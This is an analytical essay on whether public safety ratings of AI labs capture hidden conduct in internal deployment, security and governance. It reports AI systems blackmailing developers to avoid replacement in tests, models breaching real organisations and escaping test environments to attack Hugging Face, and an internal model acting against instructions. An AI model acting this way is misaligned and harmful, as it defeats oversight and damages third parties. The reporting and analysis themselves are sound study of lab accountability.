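Only one of the 37 indicators is mainly about internal deployment. It covers whether a company has technical controls to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour when it uses its models internally. If indicators counted equally within each domain, this one would be about 4% of the overall grade. The survey had three questions about internal deployment and sixteen about whistleblowing. The indicator on dangerous capabilities explicitly focuses on external deployment, because companies disclose too little about internal use.

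The subject also comes up elsewhere in the Index. The institute credits Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its frontier safety policy. It also records that outside testers finished testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun, whereas Meta's testers finished before broad internal use of its model. This information about hidden conduct is valuable because it shows how long people inside a lab may be using a model before any outsider has finished testing it, but the institute has only the companies' own statements as evidence.

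The Index does not directly measure how well a lab protects its model weights from theft. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in this protection because they rarely disclose it, and it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. Those assessments mostly concern whether a model could help someone break into other people's computers, so a lab could do them thoroughly and still guard its own weights badly.

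The Index does count some evidence related to security. One indicator covers whether a company lets anyone download its weights, because people who have them can remove the safeguards. However, a lab that keeps its weights private may still have weights that are easy to steal. Another indicator covers the containment measures that a frontier safety policy promises, and reviewers praised Google DeepMind for linking its policy to security levels drawn from work by the research organisation RAND. Breaches that become public count as incidents, and the Index mentions hackers who stole 450 code repositories from Mistral and a DeepSeek database that researchers found open to anyone on the internet.

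The indicators for boards concern formal powers. They cover whether a company's legal structure puts safety before profit and whether its policy assigns responsibility for risk. Reviewers noticed that OpenAI's leaders may override the internal group that advises them on safety, but this doesn't show an outsider whether they have ever done so. Reviewers also noticed that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which body could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. None of the indicators is designed to assess a board's decisions about training, using or shelving a particular system.

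Outside reports give more direct evidence of labs' actual decisions. According to press reports that the Index cites, twelve OpenAI employees flagged the conversations of a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and recommended telling the police. Managers allegedly rejected the recommendation, and the company only banned the account. Outsiders learned of this decision after the killings. They may struggle to distinguish a careless lab from a careful one until a bad decision causes visible harm or someone leaks it.

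### Meta's whistleblowing policy

The Index contains a small case in which Meta's practice contradicts its whistleblowing policy, which sets out how employees can report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them if they do. The Future of Life Institute gave the policy reasonable scores for quality, but found that Meta was undermining it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. Meta got a D+ for governance and accountability.

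A rating based only on the policy would have missed this. The institute noticed the mismatch because it separately rates how companies have treated people who raise concerns, and because outsiders had reported on Meta's conduct. Reviewers found similar mismatches at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. These cases fit the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, in which an organisation's formal policy has little to do with its daily work. They do not show that writing a good policy made any of the companies treat its critics worse, which the stronger version of premise 4 would require.

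Even a separate indicator works only if someone speaks up, and when employees are too frightened to complain, journalists may have no dispute to report. The reviewers had no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some concluded that there was little to evaluate, while others thought the lack of reported incidents was worth noting.

The Index could affect what labs do. The Future of Life Institute suggests how each company could improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". It advises DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral to publish a full safety framework, which a company could do without changing much else. But it advises OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins, and to end its leaders' power to override their safety advisers. Following that advice would change conduct that outsiders can't see. They could confirm the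 new rule about advisers from OpenAI's published policy, but would have to trust the company about when it did the assessments.

### AI Lab Watch and its critics

AI Lab Watch gave companies percentage scores in categories such as deployment, security, internal governance and alignment research. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it on his own in 2024 and last updated it in September 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced a rewritten version, he said "I don't feel great about the numbers" and that he saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

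One reader asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Someone who had helped design the site added that the numbers helped visitors see where companies differed most, which would otherwise be buried in prose. Another reader wanted to keep the descriptions but drop the percentages, and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Nobody in the discussion answered. A percentage on this kind of scorecard is the share of available points a company earned, which need not correspond to any particular level of safety.

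At the launch in 2024, one commenter had made a more damaging criticism, suspecting that the security scores ranked companies backwards. The commenter argued that large technology companies had run secure cloud services for years, and that start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic would need years to catch up. Stein-Perlman called the comment as a whole very helpful but said he disagreed with some of its factual claims.

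The same critic also found the governance scores odd. They seemed to depend heavily on whether a company was a non-profit or had another special legal form, even though leaders of older companies such as Microsoft and Google have to work through more internal processes and cannot decide as much alone. The critic estimated that about half of the governance points went to whistleblower policies and to avoiding non-disparagement agreements, and none to having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee.

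This dispute did not show that the scores were backwards, because the critic inferred good security from a company's age and experience, which are also only indirect signs, and neither side had inspected anyone's defences. Another commenter thought that a company should earn security points only by demonstrating that it can protect its weights, not by saying that it can. But he could think of no demonstration that would fully convince him. He thought that letting well-funded professional attackers try to break into a secured server would be reasonable evidence for part of the problem.

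The scorecard also had a good defence from one supporter, who observed that people worried about catastrophic risks from AI are often accused of preferring Anthropic because they know people there, and that many of them could not say exactly how it differs from OpenAI. A table of public facts gives them a better basis for judgement than their social ties. Someone who stopped using scorecards because they leave out hidden conduct might make worse judgements if they relied on reputation or friendship instead.

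The critic who questioned the security scores also found Microsoft's 1% for risk assessment strange. Microsoft and the other companies had signed voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing for dangerous capabilities, so the critic concluded that they were all doing this testing. The critic was treating a company's signature as evidence of what it does internally.

### The commitments to the White House

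In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models for dangers, protecting their weights and labelling AI-generated content. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept them.

They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. A company earned a point if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and otherwise got zero. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because promises such as "advancing privacy" were vague.

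The researchers used only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because companies could control their own scores by deciding what to publish. But a company could also raise its score just by describing something it already did, and hidden conduct that contradicted its documents would not lower it.

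The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The same three companies lead the AI Safety Index, in a slightly different order. Both ratings draw largely on what companies publish, which weakens their agreement as confirmation. The Index also uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research, so it is not fully independent of that scorecard either.

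Some points meant very little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, in many cases because they did not make models that produce either. All 16 got a point for having a forum to share information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company's other conduct worked against those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

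Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. The three indicators were cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of them, and only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider threat programme. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but this can't be right. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two indicators, so the average could not exceed 21%.)

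These results do not show that eleven companies had poor security. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they did so, and publishing too much detail could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues say that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing evidence of it. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. Meta, which also scored zero, had released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so it had little reason to protect those weights from theft.

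A zero therefore means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of security. A company with excellent but secret defences would get the same score as one with none. A company that described good defences and then let them lapse would keep its points. Wang and colleagues argue that the silent companies could probably disclose more without helping attackers, because at least one company had met each of the three security indicators. Disclosing more would raise their scores even if their weights were no safer.

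## Do AI labs shape public releases and publications to suit outside judges?

Some companies have since said more about how they guard their weights. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that 8 of the 13 companies they scored described measures to stop anyone copying or releasing their flagship model's weights without permission. They attribute part of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results to the Index itself, which led some companies to publish this information for the first time. Even Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other details, disclosed enough to earn the point.

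This is roughly what premises 2 and 3 predict. The companies cared what an outside judge thought of them, and they worked on what the judge could see. But this is one indicator out of a hundred, and the rest of the Index's record is more mixed.

### Three rounds of transparency scores

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced an index that scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they tell the public about their models, from the training data to the rules for customers. Its makers said they wanted to encourage developers to share more. For the first edition, they searched for public information on ten developers, who scored an average of 37 out of 100.

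For the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports. Fourteen developers did so, and the average score rose to 58. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that all eight developers scored both times had improved, by 19 points on average. The typical developer disclosed information on 16 or 17 indicators that had not been public before. Some of these disclosures took little effort, such as clarifying that a company used no human labour to create training data. Several companies made a more substantial disclosure, revealing for the first time how much computing power they had used.

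In 2025 the average fell 17 points to 41. But 55 of the indicators were new, many were stricter, and the set of companies had changed, so the drop is not a direct measure of change in openness. Only seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six themselves. Six companies appear in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
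| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

(Some of these scores come from adding or subtracting the changes that the two papers report.)

The best evidence that companies respond to the judges comes from the 2025 round of the Index. The researchers sent each company its draft scores and asked for a reply. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, which raised scores by 9.71 points on average, nearly a quarter of the final average. IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, wrote almost every disclosure in the format of the researchers' examples. This was legitimate, and IBM disclosed things that hardly any other company did, including an estimate that its model had cost $10 million to build.

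But the larger companies did not try nearly as hard. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the table, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to be highly transparent. If so, that would limit how much effort the Index draws away from other work.

Companies also withdrew information they had previously given. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 models. Ten of the 23 companies the researchers contacted did not take part, and one said its team was too busy. Companies usually put commercial secrecy ahead of a good score. Anthropic, for example, answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantage.

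Bommasani and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell why a company changed what it discloses. They cite an older case with a rough comparison group. In 2017, researchers showed that facial recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, all three had narrowed the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as those three had in 2017. This suggests that being named in an audit matters more than any general trend in the industry. Responding to the audit also improved the products, because it measured how well the systems worked rather than what the companies said about them.

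### Meta and the chatbot leaderboard

Companies have gone further to score well on a public ranking that can bring them customers. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Journalists, researchers and companies treat the resulting leaderboard as a guide to which model is best.

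In April 2025, the Llama 4 variant that Meta entered on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was not the model it released to the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants there in the month before the launch. The organisers let some companies test privately without publishing all the scores, and did not require the version on the leaderboard to match the one customers could use. Google tested ten private variants between January and March. The paper found no academic lab that had tested any.

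Selecting the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the top score is probably partly due to luck, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional effect. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and luck in the voting makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 rating points. The best copy should then score about 20 points above its true level. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other companies' models ranked between them. Two slightly different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

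Companies can also train models to do well on the Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test set modelled on the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it hardly improved on other tasks. They didn't show that any company had trained its models this way. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and felt that the site had shown its models too rarely. They disclosed this interest, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

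Yann LeCun, then leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, has since confirmed the general picture. He told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was about to found a start-up and harshly criticized Meta's management, so he was hardly neutral. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" afterwards, as Small (2026) reports in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, which suggests that gaming a public test can backfire once people notice.

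A lab's effort to climb the leaderboard is the clearest case of trying to raise a score instead of improving what it measures. But the leaderboard measures what users like, and a high rank helps sell the model. People who judge labs on safety can offer much less, so we should expect labs to put less effort into pleasing them.

### Test reports that leave out the reasoning

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman turned from scoring companies to reading their safety reports closely. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish test results without explaining why those results show a model is safe.

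OpenAI reported four tests of whether its o3 model knew enough biology to help someone make a weapon. The model matched or beat human experts on three of them, and OpenAI said it did well enough on the other that the test was nearly useless for measuring further progress. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that o3 was below its threshold for high risk, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind shared only six multiple-choice tests of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not compare the scores with human scores. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not say what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion relied on.

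Stein-Perlman's other complaint is about elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best it can do. A tester who withholds useful tools or allows only one attempt will underestimate what a determined user could achieve. After Meta reported weak results on some hacking tests, other researchers repeated them with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, but got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

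These errors mostly make models look safer than they are, as we would expect if companies wrote their reports to reassure people. But Google DeepMind published the less flattering number itself, and a company may not have devoted the time and skill that good elicitation takes. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* cautions that an exaggerated claim about a model may not be deliberate deception, because it is hard to know how well a model performs.

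The reports also raise a problem for premise 3. If labs were putting a lot of effort into visible safety work, their reports should explain their conclusions better, since that takes little time. They probably don't because few readers check the reasoning. A journalist or someone compiling a scorecard can see at once whether a company has published test results, but needs an expert to see whether the results support the conclusion. *Audit Cards* (2025) describes a similar pattern in reports on AI evaluations, most of which omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent company reports with a proposed reporting standard and called for more openness where reporting was still limited.

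What companies report also depends on what they gain from it. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only 4 tested the risks before release and published the results at the time. Good capability results attract customers, while a published risk could be cited in a lawsuit.

### Which safety research labs publish

Published safety research is harder to interpret, because a lab can have several reasons for doing it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by type 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They asked what each type of research did for a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products.

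The largest category, 39% of the papers, was about better ways of training models on human feedback. This work makes chatbots less likely to offend people, which protects a company's reputation, but it also makes them more helpful. Another 24% were about understanding what happens inside a model. Delaney and colleagues found one paper that deliberately created a misbehaving model to study it, and none on how to limit the damage from a model that is already misaligned.

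The pattern fits the companies' incentives, but it could come from a wish to look safe or a wish to sell a better product. Delaney and colleagues also deliberately left out the values of leaders and employees. They could count only published papers, and a company may not publish safety research if it would help competitors, if it would teach attackers how to get round a safeguard, or if nobody wants to write the paper. Anyone who judges a lab's safety work by its publications will therefore overrate the topics that are easiest to publish.

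In an online discussion about whether people worried about AI should work at these companies, one participant made a stronger claim. They argued that better work by a lab's safety team raises the lab's perceived safety much more than its actual safety, so investors, regulators and new recruits worry less than they should. On this view, the net effect is harmful, even when the person joining is an excellent safety researcher.

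Another participant accepted that the conclusion followed but doubted the premise. He thought imperfect safety techniques might work for long enough to matter, and that worried employees could improve a company's plans and culture without publishing anything. He also doubted that outsiders could tell a good safety team from a mediocre one, in which case better research would hardly change how safe the lab looked. He added that some safety work, such as monitoring models for dangerous abilities, should make a lab look less safe. The critic replied that this too was good marketing, because a company that needs a team to watch for dangerous abilities must have very powerful models.

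The strongest part of the reply seems to me to be its doubt that outsiders can judge the quality of the research, but that doubt is less reassuring than it sounds. If they can't, a safety team and a list of papers may be enough to impress them, and the lab gains little reputation from doing the work well. Neither participant offered a measurement of perceived or actual safety, so the claim remains a plausible conjecture.

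### Bad news that labs publish themselves

A lab that cared only about appearances would presumably not publish alarming findings about its own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that in test scenarios the model had blackmailed developers who tried to replace it. The finding attracted a lot of attention, although one reader who looked for the details complained of finding only a few lines. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

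These disclosures are evidence against a crude version of premise 3, in which labs hide whatever looks bad. They are weaker evidence against a subtler version, in which labs publish what makes them look good to outsiders. A frightening result about a model can make the company that found it look careful and candid, and it also advertises the model's capabilities. Labs would provide stronger evidence if they regularly published unflattering findings about themselves, such as a safety test that managers overruled or a team that did not get the computing power it was promised.

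The labs' poor grades are another reason for doubt. The best overall grade in the latest AI Safety Index was a C+, yet IBM's 95 for transparency shows that a company can do very well on a public rating. Frontier labs have the money to do the same, but they evidently consider some of the points not worth the cost, so premise 2 is only partly true.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The hardest case for the argument is a promise that Anthropic gave up in public. Its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy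 relies instead on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

The case for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful rival continues and takes the lead. Anthropic was founded for a similar reason, and many people who want AI development to slow down also think all companies would have to pause together. The case against the change is that Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the pledge. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic dropped the promise as that time came closer. The newsletter Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

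Critics had accused Anthropic of breaking its word before this. In one dispute, a commenter asked them to consider how much of the gap between a lab's statements and its actions comes from deception and how much from leaders changing their minds. Version 3.0 could well be a change of mind. Anthropic announced it openly, and a company that wanted only to look good could have kept the old wording, then ignored it or interpreted "adequate" generously when the time came.

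The episode counts against the idea that labs always polish their public image, but I don't think it refutes the argument, because withdrawing a promise is also a response to being checked. Once outsiders can see whether a company has kept its word, a promise it no longer means to keep becomes a liability. The company can then change its conduct, hide the breach or withdraw the promise. If it isn't going to change its conduct, withdrawing the promise is the most honest option, but that still leaves outsiders without the safeguard they thought they had.

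Anthropic benefited from the pledge for as long as it stood, and people who joined or praised the company because of it cannot take back the help they gave. The penalty has been moderate so far. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index marked the leading labs down partly for weakening such pledges, but Anthropic still came first a few months later. The new policy also replaces a promise about the company's conduct with promises to publish documents. An outsider can easily confirm that a Risk Report exists, and may learn a good deal from it, but the report does not commit Anthropic to stop.

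Labs don't always weaken their safety policies when they revise them. Stein-Perlman called OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its frontier safety policy clearly better than the previous version, though also "totally inadequate".

Overall, there is a good case for a modest version of premise 2. Labs respond to outside judges, but they respond much more to those who influence sales, and they often accept a mediocre safety grade when a better one would require them to disclose more or move more slowly. Premise 3 is well supported for the leaderboard and for disclosures that companies made after seeing their draft scores. It is only plausible for test reports and research papers, because commercial motives, haste and sincere concern about safety could produce much the same record. None of this evidence shows that labs' work on their public record took effort away from internal deployment, security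 or board decisions.

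## What has come to light about internal deployment, security and board decisions?

Premise 4 is that a lab's hidden conduct gets worse, or diverges from the public picture, once the lab works on what its judges can see. Testing this requires comparing the hidden conduct with the public picture, and in 2025 outsiders still had very little to compare. In the second half of 2026, they learned a good deal about OpenAI, and something about several of its rivals, from disclosures, leaks and a lawsuit.

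### Internal deployment

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had almost no cases to draw on when they wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the main early study of internal deployment. They expected companies to use their most advanced AI systems internally before releasing them, and in some cases never to release them. A company that can automate its own researchers may gain more by keeping a system to itself than by selling access to it. If companies make that choice, outsiders who test public products will learn less and less about what systems a lab has.

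According to the primer, a system used internally may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get. Employees or other AI systems may have special access to it, and the company may use it for its most valuable work, above all AI research. Stix and colleagues worried most about a system that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors, and about a company that gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside notices. They conceded that no public evidence showed whether companies scrutinised internal systems less than public ones.

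They also examined more than 20 US and EU laws and proposals, and found that the word "deploy" could in most cases be read to include internal use. They recommend that companies extend their frontier safety policies to internal use, set rules on which employees may use which systems, and create a dedicated board and team to oversee this. Companies would also share test results with selected staff and government agencies, and plan with governments for emergencies.

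METR, which made a similar case in the same year, recommended that labs test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It pointed out that governments require strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results. METR wanted labs to publish their policies for non-public models too. It also asked for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, because a published policy does not show that a lab follows it.

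A case of the kind these researchers had in mind became public on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that, during limited internal use, an internal model had taken unwanted actions that the company's tests had not anticipated. Until then, the public had known of the model from OpenAI's announcement about two months earlier that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry. OpenAI had paused employees' access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

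The public heard about the pause several weeks after the model had returned to use. One of the incidents had left a public trace, because the model had posted its work on a public coding site despite instructions to share the results only inside the company. Other people saw the post and built on the method, but they would have had little reason to suspect anything had gone wrong.

OpenAI disclosed all this itself, saying the lessons might help others prepare. The episode is partly reassuring, since staff noticed the problem and stopped. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. But outsiders can't confirm that rating from the post, and OpenAI chose which incidents to describe.

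Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed a more serious failure. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises against fictional targets. The earliest incidents dated from April. The exercises belonged to an outside contractor, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic had left the test machines connected to the internet. Outsiders could see Mythos 5's results on hacking benchmarks in its system card, but they could not see how well Anthropic contained its models during testing.

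Anthropic reviewed its test runs only because OpenAI had announced on 21 July that OpenAI models had escaped from a test. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found suspicious records the same day and halted all its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, which involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The evidence had been in its records for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case six weeks later, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

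The same contractor also worked for other labs. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular regarded breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue and had told all four companies about it in late July. The companies disclosed it separately. Meta had done so by early August, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported its explanation that Irregular had wrongly given the model internet access. Google was the last to disclose, in September. A count of publicly known incidents in mid-August would have included some at Anthropic and Meta but none of this kind at Google, although all four companies had known of the problem for about the same time.

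### Security

The best-documented older case is an intrusion at OpenAI in early 2023. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that a hacker got into the company's internal messaging and copied details about its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They gave two reasons: the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

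The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024, from two people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, had already alluded to it on a podcast. After the intrusion he had sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the reasons were political, while the company said he was dismissed for leaking and denied that his security concerns played any part.

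The breach shows how much a rating based on company documents can miss. Newspapers had covered it by July 2024, but the study by Wang and colleagues did not count press reports, so the breach could not affect OpenAI's points for protecting model weights. However, the hacker took discussions, not weights.

In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain its own models within the environment where it was testing them, and its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November, says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It contrasts this with OpenAI's earlier assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. No court has yet ruled on these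 allegations.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the attack, without knowing whose models were responsible. An OpenAI security engineer told a conference in August that staff had not realised their models had broken out until Hugging Face reported the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But the company had had some warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on a report OpenAI released on 26 August. OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), devotes a section to how far its safeguards covered internal evaluations.

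OpenAI published its post about the paused model the day before it acknowledged the attack. It wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access. This may well have been accurate, because the statement concerned employees' use of one model and the attack happened during tests. But a reader on 20 July would still have thought that OpenAI controlled its models much better than it did.

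In September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described e-mails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the attack. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since conceded it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

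In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents arrested one of its engineers, whom prosecutors charged with planting it. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that former employees were not surprised. Five people told Reuters that staff had been warning top leaders and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. For example, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, separately, under strict controls.

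The investigation also reported intrusions by outsiders. In July, three researchers from a security firm broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some of the company's internal systems. OpenAI thanked them for reporting it. In late October, another firm said it had hacked into Anthropic and read staff discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic, describing the same intrusion, mentioned business contacts and basic account records. Nobody outside Anthropic and that firm can easily tell which description is more complete.

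In its lawsuit, California says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than either OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. The number is hard to interpret because the complaint's opening does not define a loss of control, and some cases may be as minor as the low-severity ones in OpenAI's July post. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has been sharing information with the Attorney General constructively.

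### Board decisions

Decisions by directors and top executives are harder to document than break-ins, because no victim discovers them. In the best-known case, OpenAI's non-profit board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Outsiders could confirm that the board had the formal power to dismiss him, but he returned after a chaotic week and a mass revolt by employees. Fortune (2025) reports that people attributed the dismissal to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, particularly about AI safety.

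If those concerns were justified, the directors had a similar problem to outsiders, because a board learns about a company largely from its executives and can end up judging a lab by what the lab chooses to show. The employees who took their security warnings directly to OpenAI's directors gave them another source. It is not clear what the directors did with the warnings, though NDTV reports that some staff concluded management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

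Two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, later wrote to Altman about what they called a discrepancy between his public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions. He had described AI as a possible threat to public safety and national security. They wrote that board members and employees had repeatedly warned that the company was sacrificing safety for profit, in part by making it harder for staff to alert regulators and the public. They asked about OpenAI's whistleblower protections and conflict-of-interest rules.

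OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to work on controlling the most dangerous kind of AI. In 2024, anonymous sources told Fortune that the company had never delivered it (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had made the promise, but they couldn't see how much computing power the researchers actually got.

At Anthropic, the dispute is about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company has presented as a way to put safety and wide benefit ahead of profit. AI Lab Watch found from public information that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but Anthropic had not said how large. If a few investors held most of the shares, they might easily reach the required majority. Even if they never used this power, the threat of it could keep the trustees from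 acting against their wishes.

Anthropic had also not said who was on its board or among the trustees, or whether the trust had elected a director in the autumn of 2023 as expected. AI Lab Watch inferred that the unpublished details were probably weak, because it could not see how publishing a percentage would harm the company. The suspicion is reasonable, but silence is only indirect evidence of what a contract contains, since a lawyer may advise keeping an agreement private for reasons unrelated to how outsiders would judge it.

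In a later forum discussion, an Anthropic employee referred critics to the company's certificate of incorporation and to a web page that listed five directors and four trustees. The employee said that removing the trust's right to appoint a majority of the board would require either the trust's approval or extremely difficult amendments. The employee also said that trustees receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, and that Anthropic consults them on changes to its frontier safety policy.

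A critic in that discussion accepted that the trust had strong formal powers but doubted that it used them. He pointed out that it had been slow to appoint directors and that none of them was an outside expert on AI safety. He also cited a magazine article in which a company lawyer reportedly reassured investors that what happened at OpenAI could not happen to them. The employee called that article materially wrong in several respects. Anthropic's investors would like to hear that the trust is weak, while people worried about safety would like to hear that it is strong. Any gap between the trust's powers and how it uses them could therefore have arisen without anyone planning it, as in some of the companies Crilly and colleagues studied.

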